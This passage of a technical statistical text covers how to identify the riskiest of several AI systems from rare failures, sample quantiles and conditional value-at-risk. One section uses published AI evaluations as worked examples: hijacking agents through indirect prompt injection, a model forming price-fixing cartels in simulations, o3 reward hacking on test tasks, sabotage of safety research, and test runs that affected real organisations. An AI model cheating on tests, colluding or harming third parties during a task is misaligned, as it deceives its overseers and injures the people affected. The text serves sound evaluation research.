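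Few tests of 10,000 runs meet this standard. Even when A is compared with D, which almost never fails, A produces the required five failures in only about 5% of such tests. A system with failure probability p needs 9.2/p runs to have a 95% chance of five failures, which is 46,000 runs for A. This is about three times the lower bound of 3.1/p from the previous section.

### Posterior probabilities and the prior

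A Bayesian analysis gives the probability that the first system is worse, which a p-value does not. It requires a prior, a distribution describing which failure probabilities were plausible before the test. A uniform prior treats all values between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. After k failures in n runs, it gives a Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k) distribution for the failure probability. Bowyer and colleagues recommend this method for small benchmarks. They compare two models by drawing many pairs of values, one from each model's distribution, and counting how often the first value is larger.

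When the second system has no failures and failures are rare, a formula replaces the simulation:

P(first is worse) ≈ 1 − (n₁/(n₁ + n₂))^(k+1),

where k is the number of failures of the first system. With 2 failures against 0 in 10,000 runs each, this is 1 − 1/8, or 0.875. With 5 against 0 it is 0.984.

When one system has failed 5 times and the other has not failed, the remaining doubt about which is worse is 1/64, half the p-value of the exact test. Bowyer and colleagues cite Altham's 1969 explanation of the difference, which is that the exact test is equivalent to a Bayesian analysis with two very different priors. One favours failure probabilities near zero for the system that failed, and the other favours probabilities near one for the system that did not. The exact test is cautious because both priors favour the opposite conclusion.

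Suppose one system has had 1,000 runs, another has had 10,000, and neither has failed. The formula gives a probability of 10/11, or 0.91, that the less tested system is worse. This figure reflects only how much each system has been tested. The uniform prior gives both systems an average failure probability of one half before testing, and 10,000 clean runs lower this estimate more than 1,000 do. Ranking systems with no failures by the 3/n bound also places the least tested system as the worst. Such a ranking can help decide which system to test next, but it does not justify withdrawing one.

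The table shows how the probability that the first system is worse depends on the prior. A Beta(*a*, *b*) prior is roughly equivalent to having already seen *a* failures in *a* + *b* runs.

| Prior for each system | 2 failures against 0, 10,000 runs each | No failures, 1,000 runs against 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 0.875 | 0.91 |
| Jeffreys, Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| Beta(1, 100,000) | 0.875 | 0.52 |
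| Beta(10, 100,000) | 0.67 | 0.57 |

The Jeffreys and uniform priors are both standard choices for someone who claims to know nothing. The choice between them makes little difference when failures are plentiful, but here it changes the second result from 0.91 to 0.81. The third prior puts the expected failure rate at about one in 100,000 runs, an assumption strong enough that the 9,000 extra clean runs have little effect on the result.

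The last row is a simple form of pooling. A developer has seen 10 failures in 100,000 runs of closely related earlier versions and treats that record as if it belonged to each new system. Two failures in 10,000 runs are then only one more than expected, and the probability drops from 0.875 to 0.67. Pooling works well if the systems are alike. If one is much worse than the others, pooling delays the discovery of the very system the search is meant to find. A probability above 0.95 requires 4 failures against 0 under the uniform prior and 9 against 0 under the pooled prior.

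Winkler and colleagues built a prior for a new contrast agent, a substance used in X-ray imaging, from the record of an established one. The established agent causes a serious reaction in 15 of 10,000 patients, and the new one has caused none in its first 167. The 3/n bound on the new agent's rate is 1.8%, twelve times the old rate. Their prior is centred on the old rate, with a 95% chance that the new rate is less than five times as high. After the 167 patients, their estimate of the new rate is 0.022%, with a 95% bound of 0.11%.

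The 3/n bound is far too pessimistic in this example, but the new estimate looks too optimistic. At the old rate, 78% of groups of 167 patients would have no reaction, so the data hardly distinguish the two agents. Yet the estimate is only a seventh of the old rate, because the prior, Beta(0.042, 27.96), puts most of its weight on rates extremely close to zero, and a few observations without a reaction remove most of the remaining weight.

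They also warn against using a cautious bound in further calculations. In one screening programme, a newborn was the first to test positive after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the 3/n bound as the false-positive rate gave a 1.8% chance that the child had the disorder, while their best estimate of the rate gave 5.3%. The same problem can arise when a developer compares systems. Using 3/n as the failure probability of a system that had no failures is cautious about that system, but it makes a competing system that did fail look better than it should.

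### Why normal approximations fail

The usual 95% interval for a failure probability is the observed rate p̂ plus or minus 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n). If nothing fails, p̂ is zero and the interval has zero width, which wrongly suggests certainty, as Bowyer and colleagues point out. Bootstrap intervals, which repeatedly resample the observed results, also have zero width in this case because resampling zeros yields only zeros. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) notes that intervals based on the known range of the scores still have some width.

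With 10,000 runs of each configuration, the nominal 95% interval would contain the true failure probability in about 86% of tests for A, 63% for B and 10% for C. Nearly all the misses would occur in tests with no failures. A comparison based on the normal distribution also overstates the evidence for a difference. For 3 failures against 0, it gives a one-sided p-value of 0.04, while the exact value is 0.125.

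Dong and Zhu (2017), in *Three Asymptotic Regimes for Ranking and Selection with General Sample Distributions*, measured the effect on selection in a deliberately extreme example. In the terms used here, the first system loses exactly 0.008 in every run, and the second loses 1 with probability 0.001 and otherwise loses nothing, so the first has the larger expected loss. For a tolerated error probability of 0.01, the normal approximation gave a sample size of 111 runs. In a million simulated experiments, the procedure selected the wrong system with probability 0.106, more than ten times the tolerated probability.

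A single failure explains the result, because one loss of 1 in 111 runs gives the second system a sample mean of 0.009, which is above 0.008. The chance of at least one failure in 111 runs is 10.5%. From 126 runs on, one failure is not enough to cause the wrong selection, and the error probability falls to 0.7%. It then rises again because more runs make a second failure more likely. Dong and Zhu found an error of 1.6% at 188 runs, the number recommended by a compromise method. The normal approximation misses these jumps because it treats the error as a smooth function of the number of runs.

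A third rule, based on the decay rate, needed 477 runs and had an error of 0.15%. Of the three, only this rule keeps the error below the tolerated level for every distribution, but it requires knowing the distributions in advance. When Dong and Zhu used exponentially distributed losses and a tolerated error of 0.05, the normal approximation was accurate, with an error of 0.0497.

### Reporting every system that could be the worst

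A developer who observes 2, 1, 0 and 0 failures in four systems can report every system that the results do not rule out as the worst, rather than naming just one. *csranks* (2024), which describes a software package for ranking under uncertainty, defines such sets for the best few of many candidates. It obtains the set for the worst by reversing the sign of every score.

When the data are failure counts, the developer can compare each system with every other using the exact conditional test, and exclude a system if at least one other has failed significantly more often. With K systems, each comparison uses an error level of 0.05/(K − 1). The true worst system is compared with K − 1 others, so the chance of wrongly excluding it is at most 5%.

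For four systems the level is 0.017, and typical results would be these:

| Runs of each system | Failures of A, B, C and D | Possible worst systems |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2, 1, 0, 0 | A, B, C, D |
| 100,000 | 20, 10, 1, 0 | A, B |
| 1,000,000 | 200, 100, 10, 1 | A |

In the second row, comparing 20 failures with 10 gives a p-value of 0.049. A developer who tested only this pair would have just enough evidence to call A worse, but after allowing for all the comparisons, B stays in the set. This result is useful if the plan is to withdraw any configuration that might be the worst.

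*Finite- and Large-Sample Inference for Ranks using Multinomial Data* (2024) studied such sets for political parties in opinion polls. Rare failures spread over equally tested systems much as votes spread over parties, so the findings are relevant here. In simulations, the exact sets reached their intended coverage in every design, even with very small samples, where some bootstrap sets fell short. The exact sets could also be considerably shorter when few respondents chose some of the parties, which is the case most like rare failures.

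An untested system always stays in the set, and two systems with no failures both stay in, however unequal their numbers of runs. More testing of the systems with no failures can shrink the set, even if the failing system is not run again. If A has failed twice in 10,000 runs, about 67,000 runs of C without a failure would exclude C at the stricter level. C has roughly an even chance of completing that many runs without a failure, and D has a 93% chance.

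### Do published counts support the published order?

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a competition in which 464 people tried to hijack AI agents with instructions hidden in material such as e-mails, web pages and code. Of 271,588 attempts against 13 models, 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the attempts were evenly divided, each model faced about 20,900, and roughly 100 succeeded against Claude and 1,800 against Gemini.

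Chance could not explain that gap if the attempts were independent, but they are not, because one person's attempts resemble each other. A crude correction is to count all of a person's attempts on a model as one observation. Most models had between 130 and 160 attackers, so the two rates then correspond to about 1 and 12 successes. The p-value is 0.002, so the order of the two extremes still holds. The order of neighbouring models is much less certain. If attempts were independent, a model would need an attack success rate of about 0.62% to be distinguishable from Claude's 0.5%. Under the crude correction, it would need a rate of nearly 5%. The true threshold is probably between these figures, but it could be higher because, as Dziemian and colleagues note, a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence.

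According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 business simulations and the earlier Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. The coin-toss version of the test does not apply because these failures are not rare, so we need the exact version, which accounts for the fact that each run can fail only once. If the 13 runs with cartels were distributed at random among the 24, Fable 5 would have at least 9 of them with probability 0.0498. Under the uniform prior, the probability that Fable 5 has the higher rate is 0.976. The counts support ranking Fable 5 as the worse of the two, but only narrowly, since the p-value would be 0.11 if it had formed cartels in one fewer run.

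METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that an early version of OpenAI's o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a collection of test tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had the impression that o3 cheated substantially more often than previous models, but had not measured the frequency across models. Even if an earlier model never cheated, each model would need about 1,300 runs for a 95% chance that o3 produces the five failures the exact test requires. If the earlier model cheated half as often as o3, the lower bound from the previous section would be about 3,600 runs of each. Both models would also have to attempt the same mix of tasks, because o3 cheated more than 43 times as often on another set, RE-Bench, as on HCAST.

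Test results can't show which system is worst if none of the systems failed. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research and found no confirmed case in any of them. If each model had been through 1,000 independent runs, its rate of sabotage in the tested scenarios could still be as high as 0.3%, and any of the four could be the worst.

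It can also be unclear what to count as one failure. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's review of 141,006 cybersecurity test runs, which found six runs in which a model had affected real organisations. The six runs made up three incidents, and four of the runs affected the same organisation. SecurityWeek reports that a later scan of transcripts missed by the first review found a fourth incident. Suppose that all six original runs had come from one of two equally tested models. If they are counted as six independent failures against none, the p-value is 1/64, which is low enough to identify the worse model. If they are counted as three incidents, the p-value is 1/8, and either model could still be the worse one.

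## Selecting by a quantile of the loss

If every run has a finely graded loss, a developer can compare systems by a quantile, the loss that at most a fraction a of runs exceed. The developer doesn't have to decide in advance which loss counts as catastrophic. The number of runs needed depends on how densely the losses lie near the quantile.

### The error of a sample quantile

The estimate of the quantile from n runs is the loss in position n(1 − a), rounded up, when the losses are sorted from smallest to largest. With 1,000 runs and a = 0.01, this is the 990th loss, and ten losses lie above it.

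Dong and Nakayama, in *A Tutorial on Quantile Estimation via Monte Carlo*, explain where the error comes from. Suppose a developer runs a system 10,000 times to find its 99% quantile. On average 100 losses exceed the true quantile, but the number varies between tests with a standard deviation of about 10. If 110 losses exceed it, the sample quantile is about ten places too high in the sorted list. Ten places make little difference where many runs have similar losses, and a large difference where losses are sparse. The density f at the quantile, which is the share of runs per unit of loss in that region, converts places into units of loss:

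sample quantile − true quantile ≈ (share of runs above the true quantile − a) / f.

The share in this formula has variance a(1 − a)/n, so

variance of the sample quantile ≈ a(1 − a) / (n f²).

In texts that label the quantile by p = 1 − a, the formula is p(1 − p)/(n f²), which has the same value. The approximation holds when n is large and f is not zero.

The variance of the losses themselves does not appear in the formula. Consider two systems whose losses both have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. One has normally distributed losses. The other loses 40 plus an exponentially distributed amount with a mean of 10, so its large losses become rarer more slowly. The table gives the number of runs for a 95% margin of error of one point:

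| Losses | Mean | 99% quantile | 99.9% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 384 | 5,400 | 34,000 |
| Exponential | 384 | 38,000 | 384,000 |

Estimating the mean takes the same number of runs for both systems, because it depends only on the variance, and their variances are equal. At the 99% quantile, the density is 0.0027 per point for the normal losses and 0.0010 for the exponential ones. The formula squares the ratio of these densities, so the exponential system needs about seven times as many runs.

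The formula fails when hardly any losses lie near the quantile. Suppose a system produces losses above 80 in 0.9% of runs and below 20 in all others. Its true 99% quantile is below 20, but a test of 10,000 runs has a 13% chance of producing more than 100 losses above 80, which would put the sample quantile above 80. A model that is nearly always harmless but occasionally disastrous may well have such a gap in its losses, and a few runs can then move its sample quantile from one side of the gap to the other.

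### The decay rate for quantiles

*Selecting Small Quantiles* (Pasupathy, Szechtman and Yücesan, 2010) uses the density of the ordered losses to derive the rate at which the probability of false selection falls under a fixed budget. *Practical Nonparametric Sampling Strategies for Quantile-based Ordinal Optimization* (Shin, Broadie and Zeevi, 2022) reaches the same formula for this rate under weaker conditions, with a shorter argument that turns the quantile into a count.

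Let G_i(x) be the probability that one run of system i loses more than x. The sample quantile lies above x when more than a fraction a of the runs lose more than x. Each run does so with probability G_i(x), so the question is how likely it is that a yes-or-no outcome with this probability occurs in a fraction a of the runs. The exponential rate at which this becomes unlikely is

I_i(x) = d(a, G_i(x)),

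the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the target level and the true probability of exceeding x. It is zero when x is the true quantile and grows as x moves away from it in either direction.

For the right answer b and a rival i, the decay rate then has the same form as for means:

min over x of [ w_b I_b(x) + w_i I_i(x) ].

The minimum picks out the least favourable x, the value at which the two sample quantiles are most likely to meet.

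For example, suppose two systems have exponentially distributed losses with means of 10 and 15, so their 99% quantiles are 46 and 69. If the developer splits the runs equally between them, the least favourable value is about 58. The safer system exceeds 58 in 0.29% of runs and the riskier one in 2.04%. For both sample quantiles to equal 58, each system must exceed it in 1% of its runs, so the safer one has to produce over three times its expected number of such losses and the riskier one only half. The decay rate is 0.0043 per run. If the developer had instead fixed a threshold of 58 in advance and compared how often the systems exceed it, the rate would be 0.0040. Using a quantile therefore does not avoid the many runs needed to compare rare events.

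Finding the best shares is difficult, because the developer has to solve for the least favourable x in every pair at every possible division of the runs. The problem becomes much easier if the developer only wants to know which systems have a quantile above some value c, for example because a release rule says that at most 1% of runs may lose more than 50. Each system then needs a comparison only with c. Pasupathy and colleagues show that the best shares are inversely proportional to the rates at c:

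w_i = (1/I_i(c)) / Σ_j (1/I_j(c)).

With a release rule of this kind, four systems might receive these shares:

| Runs losing more than 50 | Verdict | I_i(50) | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | passes | 0.0141 | 1.4% |
| 0.5% | passes | 0.0019 | 10.3% |
| 0.8% | passes | 0.0002 | 86.1% |
| 3% | fails | 0.0092 | 2.2% |

Most of the runs go to the system closest to the limit. The error probability falls 3.4 times as fast as with an equal split. The same calculation gives a guarantee for ranking. If c lies between the quantiles of two groups of systems, and every sample quantile falls on the correct side of c, the developer has separated the groups correctly.

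These shares depend on the loss distributions, which a developer does not know. Pasupathy and colleagues also treat the distributions as unknown but give no method for estimating the shares during a test.

### Estimating the best shares during the test

Shin and colleagues describe a naive algorithm that estimates each G_i from the losses seen so far, puts the estimates into the decay rate, and finds the shares that maximise it. The algorithm then gives the next batch of runs to the system furthest below its share. They prove that the algorithm's shares converge to the best ones, but found that it performs poorly with realistic budgets.

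One reason is sampling noise, because the calculation uses the estimated distributions over the whole range between two quantiles, where there may be few losses. In a test with two systems, this noise caused most of the error in the naive algorithm's shares. The estimated best share of a system can be zero, so the algorithm must force a minimum number of runs on every system. The computation is also slow, because the search for the best shares has to solve a separate problem to find the least favourable x.

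Their alternative, Quantile Divergence (QD), simplifies the rate. If two quantiles are close, the probability of exceeding x changes almost linearly between them, with a slope equal to the density. Writing Q_i for the quantile of system i and f_i for its density there, the decay rate for a pair becomes approximately

(Q_b − Q_i)² / { 2a(1 − a) [ 1/(w_b f_b²) + 1/(w_i f_i²) ] }.

This is the squared gap between the quantiles, divided by twice the variance that the earlier formula gives for their estimated difference. It requires only two numbers for each system, a quantile and a density. Because the gap is squared, halving it makes the selection take about four times as many runs.

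With losses in place of their rewards, the procedure looks for the worst system as follows:

1. Run every system a fixed number of times, such as 20.
2. Calculate the sample quantiles. The system with the largest becomes the provisional worst, b.
3. Estimate the density at each sample quantile with a kernel estimator, which counts the losses nearby and gives closer ones more weight.
4. Find the shares for which the smallest pairwise rate is as large as possible.
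5. Give the next batch to the system furthest below its share, and return to step 2 until the budget runs out. Then name b.

If another system ties with b, the next batch goes to whichever of the two has had fewer runs.

With two systems, the best split gives each system a share of the runs inversely proportional to its loss density at the quantile. For the 99% quantiles of the normal and exponential systems above, the normal system gets 27% of the runs and the exponential system gets 73%. A rule based on the variances of the losses would split the runs equally and would need about 21% more runs for the same precision.

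Adaptive Quantile Divergence (AQD) replaces the optimisation in step 4 with two simple checks. If w_b is less than the square root of Σ w_i² f_i²/f_b², summed over all the rivals, system b gets the next batch. Otherwise the batch goes to the rival with the smallest pairwise rate, the one the data separate least clearly from b. With two systems, AQD and QD make identical choices. For discrete losses, such as whole-number scores, both procedures use the average slope of the distribution between the two quantiles instead of a density.

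With 4,000 systems, choosing where to put the next batch took 2,379 seconds with the naive algorithm, 206 with QD and 0.135 with AQD. With four systems, every method took less than a tenth of a second. A developer with a few model configurations therefore has little reason to prefer AQD for its speed, but the lower noise of QD and AQD still matters.

### What the experiments found

Shin and colleagues compared their procedures with the naive algorithm, an equal split, and a heuristic based on confidence intervals. They looked for the system with the highest 10% or 1% quantile of a reward. If the loss is the negative of the reward, this is the system with the lowest 90% or 99% quantile of the loss.

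In the main experiments, the systems had normal distributions with equal means and different standard deviations. With four systems, the standard deviations were 1, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3 in the harder version and 1, 2, 3 and 4 in the easier one. QD and AQD had the lowest probability of false selection in both versions, with budgets of up to about 7,000 runs at the 90% level and 16,000 at the 99% level. With 400 systems, an equal split did very badly because it used most of its runs on systems far from the best. The heuristic nearly matched AQD in one of the settings with 400 systems, but did worse than an equal split in three of the settings with four systems.

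The linear approximation is poor when the quantiles lie far apart. In experiments with whole-number outcomes, the shares that QD converges to achieved only 56% to 89% of the best possible decay rate. AQD still made fewer errors than the alternatives at the budgets tested, so it was more useful to estimate a slightly wrong target accurately than to estimate the right one with more noise.

Quantiles have a clear advantage over means when losses are heavy-tailed. In one experiment the outcomes followed Student's t-distribution with one degree of freedom, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean. The error of selecting by a quantile still fell exponentially with the number of runs, because an enormous loss counts the same as any other loss above the quantile. When selecting by means, heavy tails slow the fall in error to a power of the number of runs. The drawback of using a quantile is that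 it does not reflect how large the enormous losses are.

This method may be less reliable for catastrophic outputs, because the experiments tested no level rarer than 1% and the density becomes hard to estimate further into the tail. For 10,000 runs of the normal system above, the experiments' smoothing rule gives a bandwidth of about 1.7 points. The range within 1.7 points of the 99.99% quantile contains only about one loss on average, so the density estimate there depends almost entirely on chance.

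The theory also calls for caution, because the optimality results for QD are about its shares of the runs, not directly about its error probability. For means, Li and Wan proved that the loss of exponential decay in procedures that converge to the best shares also occurs when losses are normal with unknown variances, even with only two systems. They tested several well-known procedures of this kind and saw the same pattern. Their theorem does not cover quantiles, but QD could have the same weakness because it has to learn densities, which determine its shares much as variances do for means. Reserving a small part of the budget for equal sampling would be a precaution here too.

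### Procedures that rely on normal distributions

Earlier researchers adapted methods designed for means. The standard procedures require normally distributed data, but sample quantiles may not be normal. In *Using quantiles in ranking and selection procedures*, Bekki, Fowler and colleagues (2007) therefore divided the runs into groups, calculated a quantile for each group and averaged the results, since averages are closer to normal. According to Shin and colleagues, they then applied a modified version of a classical two-stage procedure, which uses a first batch of runs to estimate how variable each system is and set the size of the second batch. In experiments with four simulated queues and the 90% quantile of the time spent in the system, the method saved much simulation effort and lost little accuracy.

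Averaging does not remove bias, which can be large for extreme quantiles. For example, a system might have exponential losses with a mean of 10. In a group of 100 runs, the sample 99% quantile is the second-largest loss. Even over a million groups, it would average about 41.9, while the true quantile is 46.1. With groups of 1,000 runs, the bias shrinks to about half a point. Shin and colleagues add that grouping leaves the best shares unchanged, as it does for means.

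Batur and Choobineh (2010), in *A quantile-based approach to system selection*, also built on the two-stage design, but they compared systems on a set of quantiles rather than one, so a developer could include both everyday and extreme losses. In *Selecting the Best Alternative Based on Its Quantile* (2021), they returned to a single quantile and presented two sequential procedures, one of which allows for systems that are practically equivalent.

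A Bayesian approach chooses each run by its expected effect on the final decision. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Sampling Allocation Procedures for Optimal Quantile Selection*, derived "myopic" policies, which plan only one step ahead. They proved that under certain conditions these policies eventually find the right system, and reported much better selection in simulations. But planning only one step ahead can be risky. Shin and colleagues, discussing an earlier version of the work, note that one of its policies could fail to find the right system for quantiles below the median, however many runs it is given. As a simple example, they note that a procedure that always runs the current leader may never return to a system with unlucky early results. Peng and colleagues' earlier version therefore switched between two policies to perform well with both small and large samples.

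Its theory also assumed normally distributed outcomes. Under this assumption, the mean and standard deviation determine every quantile, so ordinary runs provide information about the tail. But the estimated quantiles can be badly wrong if the outcomes aren't normal. The normal and exponential systems above have the same mean and standard deviation, so a fitted normal distribution gives both a 99% quantile of 73.3. This is correct for the normal system, but the true value for the exponential one is 86.1. If the normal system had a standard deviation of 11 instead of 10, the fitted distributions would wrongly rank it as the worse of the two, and more runs would make this mistake more likely.

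### Sampling until the answer is reliable

Machine-learning researchers have mostly studied the fixed-confidence design, under the name "quantile bandits". *Sequential estimation of quantiles with applications to best-arm identification and A/B testing* (Howard and Ramdas, 2019) traces the problem to work by Yu and Nikolova in 2013. Its method uses confidence sequences, which are series of intervals computed as the test runs. With a chosen probability, such as 95%, every interval in the series contains the true quantile. A developer can therefore check the results after every run and stop at any time without invalidating the guarantee.

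The limits of such an interval are themselves observed losses. For the 99% quantile, the lower limit is a sample quantile somewhat below the 99% level and the upper limit is one somewhat above it. Both levels move towards 99% as runs accumulate. One version of the formula puts the distance from 99% to each of the two levels after t runs at

1.5 √(a(1 − a) ℓ) + 0.8 ℓ, where ℓ = [1.4 ln ln(2.1t) + ln(10/α)] / t,

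and α is the chance that the interval ever misses the true quantile. The method requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution. It doesn't even need numerical losses, as long as a grader can put the outputs in order from least to most harmful.

One way to find the worst system is to keep running the system that currently looks worst and its strongest challengers until its lower confidence limit on the loss quantile is above every other system's upper limit. Howard and Ramdas's procedure, which works this way, needed five to fifty times fewer runs than earlier methods in simulations. Nikolakakis, Kalogerias and colleagues (2021), in *Quantile Multi-Armed Bandits*, eliminated systems one after another and showed that the number of runs was within logarithmic factors of a lower bound. For a fixed budget of runs, *Quantile Bandits for Best Arms Identification* (2020) divides the runs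 into phases, accepts or rejects systems as it goes, and bounds the probability of error.

These guarantees require very many runs at extreme levels. By the formula above, a 95% confidence sequence has no useful upper limit for the 99% quantile until about 3,000 runs, because the required level is above 100% before then. At the one-in-a-million level, this takes about 34 million runs. A developer who fixes the number of runs in advance and looks only once can use the largest loss as a 95% upper limit after about 300 runs for the 99% quantile, or about three million for the one-in-a-million level, by the same calculation as the 3/n rule. To name the worst system, a developer needs such a limit for every rival.

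Lau and Scarlett (2025), in *Quantile Multi-Armed Bandits with 1-bit Feedback*, showed that a procedure can select by a quantile without observing the losses themselves. Each run reveals only whether the loss was at most some threshold, and the procedure chooses the next threshold by a binary search that tolerates random answers. It eliminates a system once the confidence intervals show that another has a better quantile. For an allowed error of ε in the quantile and a known range of width λ, the number of runs grows only with the logarithm of λ/ε. In some cases, this number is close to the minimum even for procedures that observe every loss exactly. The method could suit a grader who can tell whether an output is worse than a reference example but cannot score it consistently.

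It is less suitable for very rare outcomes. The number of questions in each round is proportional to 1/Δ², apart from logarithmic factors, where Δ is a tolerance on the level of the quantile. For an extreme quantile, the tolerance starts at a and halves in each round. At the one-in-a-million level, the guarantee therefore requires on the order of a trillion questions per system for the first round alone. Howard and Ramdas's intervals need far fewer because they account for how little the number of losses above an extreme quantile varies.

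### The limit of the observed losses

Suppose two systems have exponential losses with means of 10 and 11. With the best division of runs, the variance formula gives these approximate totals for a 95% chance of ranking them correctly:

| Comparison by | Total runs |
|---|---|
| Mean | 1,200 |
| 99% quantile | 5,600 |
| 99.99% quantile | 140,000 |
| 99.9999% quantile | 6 million |

The last figure is only rough, because each system would have about three losses above its quantile.

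Ten thousand runs per system are too few to estimate the one-in-a-million quantile. Its position in the sorted list of losses is 10,000 × 0.999999, or 9,999.99, which rounds up to 10,000, so the sample quantile is the largest loss seen. It would be the same for a level of one in 20,000 or one in a billion. The chance that at least one of the 10,000 losses exceeds the true one-in-a-million quantile is 1%, so the estimate is too low in 99% of tests.

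Ranking systems by their largest losses then compares them at a level less extreme than one in a million. Half the time, the largest of 10,000 losses is below the level that a system exceeds once in about 14,400 runs, and the order of the systems at that level can differ from their order at one in a million. For example, the exponential system has a minimum loss of 40 and a mean of 50, while another system has normally distributed losses with a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 20. At one in 14,400, the quantiles are 136 for the exponential system and 146 for the normal one. At one in a million, they are 178 and 165. The exponential system is worse at the level the developer cares about, but the normal system would have the larger maximum in more than three-quarters of tests with 10,000 runs each. Getting the order right with so few runs requires an assumption about how the tail continues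 beyond the largest observed loss.

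## Selecting by conditional value-at-risk

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average loss over the worst fraction a of runs, so unlike a quantile, it reflects how large the losses in the tail are. But a few very large losses can decide the result. No procedure can guarantee a correct choice unless the developer knows some limit on how large and how frequent such losses can be.

### Estimating CVaR from test runs

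Suppose ten runs of a system produce losses of 0, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 10, 20 and 54, and a is 0.2. The worst fifth is the two runs with losses of 20 and 54, so the estimated CVaR is (54 + 20)/2, or 37. If a were 0.25, the worst quarter would be two and a half runs, so the loss of 10 would get half weight and the estimate would be (54 + 20 + 5)/2.5, or 31.6.

The minimisation formula gives the same answer. For n runs it is

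min over t of { t + [sum of max(L_i − t, 0)] / (na) }.

In the example with a = 0.2, na is 2. Setting t to 6 gives 6 + (4 + 14 + 48)/2 = 39, and setting it to 30 gives 30 + 24/2 = 42. Every t from 10 to 20 gives the minimum, 37. Tan and colleagues note that the formula always gives the same result as calculating from the sorted losses.

A simpler estimator adds up all losses at or above the sample quantile and divides by na. Prashanth, Jagannathan and Kolla (2019), in *Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation*, use it for continuous losses, where ties do not occur. Graded scores can tie, which can make the estimate far too high. If five of ten runs lost 1 and the others lost nothing, then with a = 0.2 it would give a CVaR of 5/2, which is more than the largest loss.

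With 10,000 runs and a = 0.01, the estimate is the average of the 100 largest losses. The other 9,900 runs only determine which losses those are. *Comparing tail forecasts* (2026) describes the same limit for forecasts of extreme losses, where the effective sample size is the number of losses beyond the forecast.

One extreme loss affects the CVaR estimate 1/a times as much as it affects the sample mean. If the largest loss in the example had been 540 instead of 54, the mean would have risen from 10 to 58.6 and the CVaR from 37 to 280. The 80% quantile would have stayed at 10.

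The minimisation formula also shows how precise the estimate is. Near its minimum the expression hardly changes with t, so a small error in the quantile has almost no effect on CVaR. What remains is the error in the average excess over the quantile, divided by a. Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation*, use this relation, which for independent runs of one system gives

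variance of the sample CVaR ≈ variance of max(L − VaR, 0) / (na²).

For the normal system from the previous section, with a standard deviation of 10, estimating the 99% CVaR to within one point takes about 8,100 runs, compared with 5,400 for the 99% quantile. For the exponential system, the CVaR takes 76,000 runs and the quantile 38,000. The difference is a little smaller when ranking systems, because their CVaRs usually lie further apart than their quantiles. Telling apart two systems with exponential losses and means of 10 and 11 takes about 7,600 runs in total using the 99% CVaR and 5,600 using the 99% quantile.

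These figures depend on tails that thin out quickly. Suppose instead that the probability of a loss above x is 1/x², for x above 1. The 99% CVaR is then 20, but the variance in the formula is infinite. In a test of 10,000 runs, a single loss above 2,000 adds about 20 points to the estimate, doubling it. This happens in about one test in 400. With 100,000 runs, doubling the estimate takes a loss above 20,000, and the chance falls only to one in 4,000. *Statistically Robust, Risk-Averse Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kagrecha, Nair and Jagannathan, 2020) proves that the error probability of the plain estimate can fall this slowly, as a power of the number of runs.

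### Why a guarantee needs a limit on the losses

Glynn and Juneja proved the impossibility result for means by changing a system in a way that tests are unlikely to reveal. Suppose system G has a mean loss of 1 and system F a mean loss of 1.5. Adding a loss of one million to G in one run out of a million raises its mean to about 2, which makes G the worse system.

A procedure that guarantees 95% confidence in every case has to give the right answer for both the original G and the altered one. The divergence between the two is about one in a million per run, because a run without the large loss is almost equally likely under both. The inequality behind the fixed-confidence bound then requires at least 2.12 divided by one in a million, or about 2.1 million, runs of G on average. The procedure needs these runs even if G has no hidden danger, because it has to rule the danger out.

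The same argument works with a loss of one billion in one run out of a billion. The mean rises by the same amount, but the procedure now needs 2.1 billion runs. Since the loss can always be larger and rarer, no finite average number of runs is enough.

Knowing that the means differ by at least some fixed amount does not help, because the hidden loss can be large enough to reverse their order by any margin. Knowing that every tail eventually falls exponentially does not help either, unless the developer also knows how fast. Glynn and Juneja also considered a weaker guarantee, which requires the error probability to be at most about δ only when δ is very small. The number of runs then has to grow faster than ln(1/δ).

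A hidden loss of one million in one run out of a million raises the mean by 1 but the 99% CVaR by about 100, because this CVaR averages only the worst 1% of runs. If G had a CVaR of 50 and F one of 60, adding this loss to G would raise its CVaR to about 150 and reverse their order. Agrawal, Koolen and Juneja (2020), in *Optimal Best-Arm Identification Methods for Tail-Risk Measures*, conclude that for any finite set of systems, a procedure with a guarantee over all loss distributions needs infinitely many runs on average.

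The problem mostly doesn't affect quantiles, since moving one run in a million to an enormous loss barely changes the 99% quantile. Agrawal and colleagues can therefore select by a quantile without restricting the distributions. Glynn and Juneja give an exception in which the quantile lies exactly at the edge of a wide gap between two groups of losses, so a tiny change in the distribution moves it across the gap.

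For a fixed budget, Kagrecha and colleagues studied procedures whose probability of choosing the right one of two systems approaches one as the budget grows, for all distributions that meet a condition slightly stronger than having a finite mean. They proved that if the system with the lower CVaR has a power-law tail, the probability of false selection falls more slowly than exponentially. If all tails fall at least exponentially, this probability can fall exponentially even when the tail parameters are unknown. A fixed budget makes this easier because the procedure never has to certify that its error probability is below δ, but the developer therefore does not learn how small that probability has become.

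### What a limit costs

The argument fails if the loss is capped, because a very rare loss can then no longer be large enough to raise CVaR much. Suppose the harm score cannot exceed 100, a is 0.01 and a system's other losses are close to zero. To raise the system's CVaR by 10 points, a hidden loss must occur in at least one run in 1,000. Ruling out such a loss at 95% confidence requires at least about 2,100 runs.

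Guarantees that cover every distribution below the cap are much more expensive. For means, Glynn and Juneja give a rule of

2b² ln((K − 1)/δ) / Δ²

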